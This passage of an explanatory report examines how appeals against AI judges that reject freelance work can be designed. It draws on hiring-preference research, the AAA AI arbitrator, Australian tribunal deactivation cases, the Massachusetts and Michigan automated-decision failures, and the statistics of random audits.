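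The case for giving reviewers enough time, real power to reverse decisions and no quota rests more on common sense than on experiments. A reviewer with a target of 30 appeals an hour has two minutes for each, which isn't enough to read a 20-page translation. A reviewer who may reverse only 10% of rejections and has reached that limit must uphold the next one, however good the work is. Companies do put this kind of pressure on people who work alongside an algorithm. naviHealth set a target for lengths of stay, and staff could be disciplined if they strayed from the model's predictions.

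### Which kind of review people prefer

Workers may want a human to decide even if the human is no more accurate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human assessment from the start, or an independent bias check.

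| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrong rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides, with AI help | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Human assessment available from the start | 12.9 points |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Adding a human made a system about as attractive as preventing two-thirds of its wrong rejections. Participants didn't value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake. Another explanation is that participants doubted the appeal would work, since the description didn't mention its success rate.

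A company could exploit this preference by adding a person who approves whatever the AI recommends. Applicants might like the system better even though it rejected the same people. A preference for human review is a good reason to offer it, but it isn't evidence that the human reviewer is useful.

The results of other experiments are less consistent. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, but they were choosing help with a prediction, and nobody was judging them. In a small study, *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students accepted AI marking for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted. In Vaccaro and colleagues' moderation experiment, no form of appeal made a decision seem fairer. An appeal may have looked better in Wang's experiment because participants compared systems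 before any decision, while Vaccaro's rated a decision that had gone against them.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

An AI can also work for a neutral organisation instead of the payer. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing because all the evidence is in documents. Sinnott explains that both sides must agree to use it.

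The Association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft's reasoning and accuracy.

There are hardly any results by which to judge the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, although the Association expected to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year. The Association's *AI Arbitrator* page lists several industry prizes, but these don't show whether the system decides cases correctly.

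The design has a clear advantage over an appeal to the payer's own AI, because the Association doesn't save the fee if the worker loses. But if the payer's AI judge and the AI arbitrator run on similar models, they may make the same errors, such as treating an unusual but good photograph as a bad one. The human arbitrator also starts from a finished draft, much like the people in Agudo's experiment who saw the AI's verdict first. The Association could reduce that risk by having the human arbitrator read the documents and record a provisional winner before opening the draft, though this would lose some of the time saved.

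### Australia's Fair Work Commission

Since 26 February 2025, many platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge the loss of their account at the Fair Work Commission, a public employment tribunal. The Australian Government (2024) describes the procedures as quick, flexible and informal, with an emphasis on restoring accounts. Workers must apply within 21 days and have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months.

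The Fair Work Commission's *Regulated Worker User Group Quarterly Update* (2025) summarises the case of Mr Hotak, an Uber driver whose account the company deactivated over an alleged incident with passengers. The decision itself, also from the Fair Work Commission, gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Uber deactivates the account |
| 24 April | Hotak applies to the Commission |
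| 19 May | Uber restores the account, just before filing its response |
| 23 September | The Commission finds the deactivation unfair |

Uber argued that the case should end because Hotak was driving again. The Commission disagreed, found that Uber had no valid reason for the deactivation, and ordered it to make up his lost pay. Hotak spent 41 days without access to his account and waited five months for a ruling. He got the account back within a month of applying, which suggests that applying for outside review can get a driver reinstated before the review is finished. He also had a union to represent him.

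The available decisions don't show what share of workers win. Some workers never get a ruling on fairness. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes an Uber driver who worked from 8 November 2025 until 3 May 2026 and lost because he was about five days short of six months. An Amazon delivery worker also lost for not having six months' regular work, according to Fair Work Mate. In another case summarised by Fair Work Mate, the Commission considered fairness and ruled for Uber, which had followed the official code on deactivations. The driver had sent no evidence beyond the application form.

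Going further is difficult. *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) reports that a driver's AI-assisted arguments failed to show an error that would let the court intervene. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber, for its part, told a transport safety regulator that the laws endanger passengers. Passengers do bear some of the risk if a tribunal wrongly reinstates a dangerous driver, just as readers do if an appeal wrongly approves an unsafe translation.

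Hotak's application is number 53 for 2025, so if the Commission numbers these applications in order, it received about one a day in the first two months. That is a tiny part of its work. HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup* reports 44,075 applications of all kinds in the 2024–25 financial year, 24% above the five-year average. A message published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations predicts that the total workload will have grown by more than 70% in three years.

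AI may be part of the reason, because it makes applications easier to write. Preliminary research by the Commission suggests that up to two in five dismissal-related claims may involve AI, according to the Australian law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026). A public tribunal could not absorb disputes over small jobs as well. If AI judges rejected a million submissions a year and 1% of those rejections led to applications, the 10,000 new cases would equal nearly a quarter of the Commission's 2024–25 total.

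### The case for AI and the case for people

For a $5 job, the alternative to an AI appeal is usually no appeal. Having a person review the work carefully costs several times the fee, and no tribunal will hear the case. A different AI could correct about 32 of the 45 wrong rejections for a few cents each. Workers who can't afford a lawyer or wait five months could use it at any hour. It would also hold everyone to much the same standard, whereas hundreds of human reviewers may vary in strictness without workers knowing.

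But the 13 workers who lose again are more likely to have done something unusual that both models misread, and they may meet the same problem at every marketplace. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with roughly 0.3% if employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably less qualified, but if one model misjudges a qualified person's CV, the others may well misjudge it too.

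A human reviewer can ask the photographer why the background is grey and learn that the client requested it by phone. An outside reviewer also doesn't save a fee by rejecting the work, and has to explain the decision to both sides. The worker can then point out a mistake in the explanation, and a higher body can hold the reviewer responsible for it. If an AI writes the explanation, someone else has to take responsibility for it.

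### Sending appeals up by value and doubt

A staged system would use AI for most appeals and people for the rest. To test it, suppose all 125 rejections in the example are appealed, 45 of good work and 80 of bad. A different AI costs ten cents per appeal and makes mistakes as often as the judge, and its errors correlate with the judge's at 0.26. A person costs $20 per appeal and makes independent mistakes 5% of the time. As before, a wrong rejection costs 1.25 times the price of the job, and a wrong acceptance costs the price. The last three columns add the cost of the reviews to the losses from the remaining mistakes.

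| Who hears the appeals | Good work still unpaid | $5 jobs | $100 jobs | $1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | $280 | $5,630 | $56,250 |
| A different AI | 13 | $160 | $2,870 | $28,560 |
| The AI, then a person if it disagrees with the judge | 15 | $980 | $2,810 | $20,160 |
| The AI, then a person if it agrees with the judge | Under 1 | $1,720 | $3,250 | $17,730 |
| A person | 2 | $2,530 | $3,180 | $9,310 |

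Using the AI alone is cheapest for jobs below about $94, and using a person is cheapest above about $130. In the narrow range between, it is best to call in a person only when the two AIs disagree. The price of the job is therefore a much better reason to involve a person than disagreement is, because a person called in only for disagreements never sees the 13 good submissions that both AIs reject. If a careful review cost $100 instead of $20, the two limits would rise to about $470 and $650.

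A marketplace that cares most about workers might want a person to check every rejection the AI confirms. Almost no good work would stay unpaid, but the payer would pay for about 15 bad submissions, and on $5 jobs the system would cost about 11 times as much as the AI alone.

Better measures of doubt would make staging more useful. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find mistakes that two models share. Given one shared mistake and one correct agreement, it ranked the mistake as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64 to 66% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in either case. A marketplace that has checked thousands of product photographs could probably use such a detector on more photographs, but shouldn't rely on it when it starts checking translations.

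The value of an appeal also includes what the worker stands to lose beyond the fee. A $5 rejection that locks a worker out of better-paid tasks should be handled like a dispute over a job worth $100 or more, and so should the thirtieth $5 rejection in a month. A closed account can cost a worker weeks of income, so a person should hear that appeal from the start, and a worker who loses should be able to appeal to an outside body.

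## What a successful appeal should change

When a reviewer finds that an AI judge has rejected good work, the payer owes the worker a remedy, and the deployer needs to check whether the same fault has affected anyone else. A marketplace may pay a photographer without correcting the judge, or do the reverse.

### What the worker should get back

Suppose an AI judge wrongly rejects a $100 photography job and a reviewer reverses the decision 60 days later. By then, the photographer has spent $30 worth of time on the appeal and lost $75 in other jobs because the rejection lowered their approval rate.

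| Loss | Amount | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fee | $100 | Payment |
| Use of the fee for 60 days, at 8% a year | $1.30 | Interest |
| Time spent on the appeal | $30 | Compensation |
| Other jobs | $75 | Compensation and a corrected approval rate |

If the payer hands over only the original $100 fee, the photographer is still about $106 worse off than if the judge had accepted the pictures.

Workers will struggle to prove that a rejection lost them other jobs, because they can't know which ones they would have got. The marketplace could estimate the loss by comparing the worker's earnings before and after the rejection, or it could pay a fixed sum. It should also remove the rejection from the worker's record instead of adding an approval, since one rejection can take 99 approvals to offset. It should do this quickly, because the worker can keep losing jobs until the rejection is removed.

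If the judge flagged the worker as dishonest, the marketplace should delete the flag and tell anyone who received it. It should also correct any other records that relied on the mistake. Texas corrected its school ratings in 2026, after experts reviewed short typed answers in state reading tests and gave about 27,200 students extra credit. Nine schools and five districts then received higher official ratings (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*). The state's automated scoring software had not marked these answers, but an AI's mistake can spread through records in the same way.

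### What losing an appeal should cost the payer

A payer that loses an appeal and pays only the fee has lost nothing by rejecting the work, because it owed the $100 anyway. If it can keep rejected work, it gains on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 40% of workers whose good work was rejected appealed, so the payer would save $100 on each of the other 60%, an average of $60 per wrong rejection. A more careful judge would only reduce that gain. Paying the successful workers the extra $106 would still leave the payer a gain of about $17 per wrong rejection.

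To remove it, the payer would have to pay a charge on top of the fee for each appeal it loses. If *a* is the share of wrong rejections that workers get reversed, the charge must be at least:

price × (1 − *a*) / *a*

On a $100 job, that is $150 if workers reverse 40% of wrong rejections and $900 if they reverse 10%. Doubling the fee, as New York's freelancer law can do on larger contracts, would be enough only if workers reversed at least half of wrong rejections.

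Even a $150 charge gives the payer no reason to accept doubtful work, because rejecting good work would cost the payer the same on average as paying for it, while rejecting bad work would still save $100. The charge would have to be about $460 before the payer accepted all work with at least a 44% chance of being good, which is the threshold when both sides' losses are counted.

A charge that high might lead payers to offer lower prices or avoid newcomers, and $460 is a harsh penalty for an honest disagreement about whether a background is white. If the worker received the full charge, groundless appeals could also become profitable. With a reviewer who grants 10% of unjustified appeals, someone with bad photographs would receive an average of $56 for $30 worth of effort.

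A marketplace could instead pay workers for their actual losses and spend the rest of the charge on random audits. Audits would also reduce the charge needed, because they catch wrong rejections that nobody appealed. If audits raised the share of wrong rejections that are reversed from 40% to 70%, the charge could fall from about $460 to about $220.

### One teacher and 1,400 essays

An AI judge may repeat a mistake on every submission that triggers it. If one fault, such as being unable to open a certain file format, caused most of the 18 wrong rejections reversed in the earlier example, it probably also caused many of the 27 that nobody appealed.

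In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint in 2025 led to the correction of about 1,400 essay scores. Software trained on essays marked by people gives most essays in the state's school tests their first score. The state then sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some essays didn't match their scores. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, marked three of them again and found that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

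The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said the review also covered the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches. It had resolved the problem by early August. The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. The department said an average of one or two students per district were affected, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district, so the number of students is unclear.

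People were already checking 10% of the essays after the software had scored them, but a teacher was the one who reported the problem. If the 75,000 essays they checked were a random sample, about 140 of them would have had wrong scores. Even if each of those scores was six points too low, the sample's average would have fallen by only about a hundredth of a point. Comparing averages would miss such a small change, but looking for essays where the software's score was far from the human's would find the errors.

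The students got new scores, but the routine check seems to have stayed the same. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays might not be enough. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the Massachusetts education department's page on its scoring methods, still listed the rate as 10% for grades 3 to 8 in late September 2025. In grade 10, both a person and the software score every essay.

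### Michigan's years of delay

Michigan's MiDAS computer system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and correcting the errors took years. MiDAS judged benefit claims, not work, but it shows what can happen if a deployer waits for individuals to challenge a faulty system. It began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later admitted that no human had checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines.

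Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The often-quoted error rate of 93% applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. When that article appeared, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still reviewing others.

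When people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. That was a strong reason to suspect the other findings too. The agency changed the system in 2015 but was still reviewing old cases in January 2017. Michigan Building Trades reports that the agency eventually announced $20.8 million in refunds. Democrats in the state legislature objected that this would not fully compensate families, because some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

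A separate lawsuit over the seized wages and tax refunds began in 2015. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) reports that not everyone wrongly accused qualified. Some people still fail credit checks because of the accusations, according to Carr.

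Massachusetts was much faster partly because schools could object while the results were still preliminary, whereas Michigan took people's money first. A marketplace could also wait until the appeal period ends before letting a rejection affect a worker's rating. The Lowell teacher could compare several essays with their scores, but a freelancer usually sees only one verdict, so the marketplace itself has to look for faults that affect more than one verdict.

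### A duty to look for others

If an appeal reveals a failure in an exam board's marking, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, already requires the board to take all reasonable steps to find other affected students, correct their results and prevent a repeat. If Ofqual tells a board about a failure at another board, it must check whether the same thing could happen in its own exams. This second requirement would suit AI judges well, because several marketplaces may use the same model.

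If a platform's decision infringed a worker's rights, the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires the platform to take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which may include changing the automated system or no longer using it. The directive does not explicitly require the platform to search for earlier victims, though the duty to correct wrongful decisions isn't limited to workers who ask.

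To find other work affected by the same error, the deployer needs records of the model version, instructions and criteria behind each verdict. If a reviewer finds that the judge rejected a photograph because it couldn't open the file, the deployer can find every rejection of the same kind of file, have the work judged again and pay the workers without waiting for them to appeal.

### How a random audit works

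A random audit can find the mistakes that appeals miss. For the 1,000 submissions in the example, it could work like this:

1. The auditor randomly draws 100 of the 875 acceptances and 100 of the 125 rejections, whether or not anyone appealed.
2. The auditor removes the verdicts and prices, mixes the two groups, and has two independent experts judge each submission. A third expert settles disagreements.
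3. The auditor scales up the results to estimate how much good work the judge rejects and how much bad work it accepts.
4. The deployer resets the threshold, pays any workers whose good work the judge rejected, and later repeats the audit on new submissions.

In a typical sample, the experts would find that 36 of the 100 rejections were good work and two of the 100 acceptances were bad. This scales up to 45 wrong rejections and about 18 wrong acceptances. We would therefore estimate that the judge rejects about 5% of good work and accepts about 18% of bad work, close to the true rates of 5% and 20%.

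The margin of error depends on whether the deployer is asking about these 125 rejections or about how the judge will do on thousands of similar jobs. The auditor has examined all but 25 of the 125, so the 95% margin for them is only about four percentage points, and between 40 and 50 were probably wrong. For thousands of similar jobs, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100), or about nine points. The true share of wrong rejections could then be anywhere from 27% to 45%, so the sample can't quite rule out a share above 44%, where the rejections do more harm than good.

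A sample of 100 rejections also can't show small improvements. If the next audit found 30 wrong rejections instead of 36, the difference could easily be chance, and confirming a real fall of that size would take nearly 1,000 rejections from each period. Estimates for small groups are even less certain. If 20 of the 100 rejections came from people writing in a second language and nine were wrong, the true share for that group could be from about 23% to 67%. Rare faults may not appear at all. A random sample of 100 Massachusetts essays would have contained none of the wrong scores about 83% of the time.

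Experts' own mistakes matter most when they check accepted work. If a single expert is wrong 5% of the time, the share of accepted submissions that look bad rises from 2.3% to about 7%, because the expert wrongly marks some of the many good ones as bad. With two experts and a third to settle disagreements, the share would be about 3% if their errors were independent.

To reset the threshold, the deployer should look at submissions that scored close to the pass mark. Although 36% are good on average, the share may be as high as 55% just below the pass mark, in which case the judge should accept that group. The auditor may need to draw extra submissions from this range to find out.

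American unemployment insurance has this kind of audit. According to the US Department of Labor, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators check them. One of the department's reports, for a state labelled "ZZ", estimates from a sample of 128 that 11.55% of 24,304 denials of one type were wrong, give or take about six percentage points. The precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked, so a large marketplace can audit its judge by checking few more cases than a small one would.

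### Publishing figures, limiting appeals and retraining

Published appeal figures help outsiders monitor an AI judge, but they can mislead. Texas has used software to score written answers in its school tests since December 2023. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The director of a school accountability centre attributes the rise to greater awareness of the process.

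Human rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The share of successful requests fell from roughly 31% to 21%, but that drop does not by itself show that the scoring improved. People had given 42% of the scores that rose, so the software did not make all the mistakes.

A marketplace that publishes only its overturn rate also has a reason to uphold bad rejections. It should publish the numbers of rejections, appeals and reversals alongside the error rates from its audits.

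AI tools make it cheap to write appeals in bulk. An unjustified appeal that wins $10 on average isn't worth $30 of a worker's time, but it is worth spending 50 cents on a chatbot to write it. If all 125 rejected workers in the example appealed, human review would still be worth its cost on $100 jobs but not on $5 jobs, where the marketplace would need a cheaper first check.

A cap on appeals per worker would save money, but it would most hurt people whose work the AI repeatedly misjudges. A small deposit, lost only if an independent reviewer finds the appeal groundless, would be fairer, though some workers couldn't afford even that. Lowering a worker's rating for complaining would be worse, and the Platform Work Directive requires EU countries to protect workers from such treatment.

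Many similar appeals may also point to a real fault. If 200 workers send nearly identical complaints about white backgrounds, the marketplace could review 20 at random and reopen all 200 if most of the 20 succeed.

Retraining the judge only on successful appeals would make it more lenient, because those appeals include none of the bad work it accepted. They also overrepresent workers who are good at arguing. Audited submissions are better training material if the deployer corrects for how the auditor sampled them. In the example, each audited acceptance stands for 8.75 submissions and each audited rejection for 1.25. The deployer should keep some of the audited work out of training and test the new version on it before using that version to decide fees.
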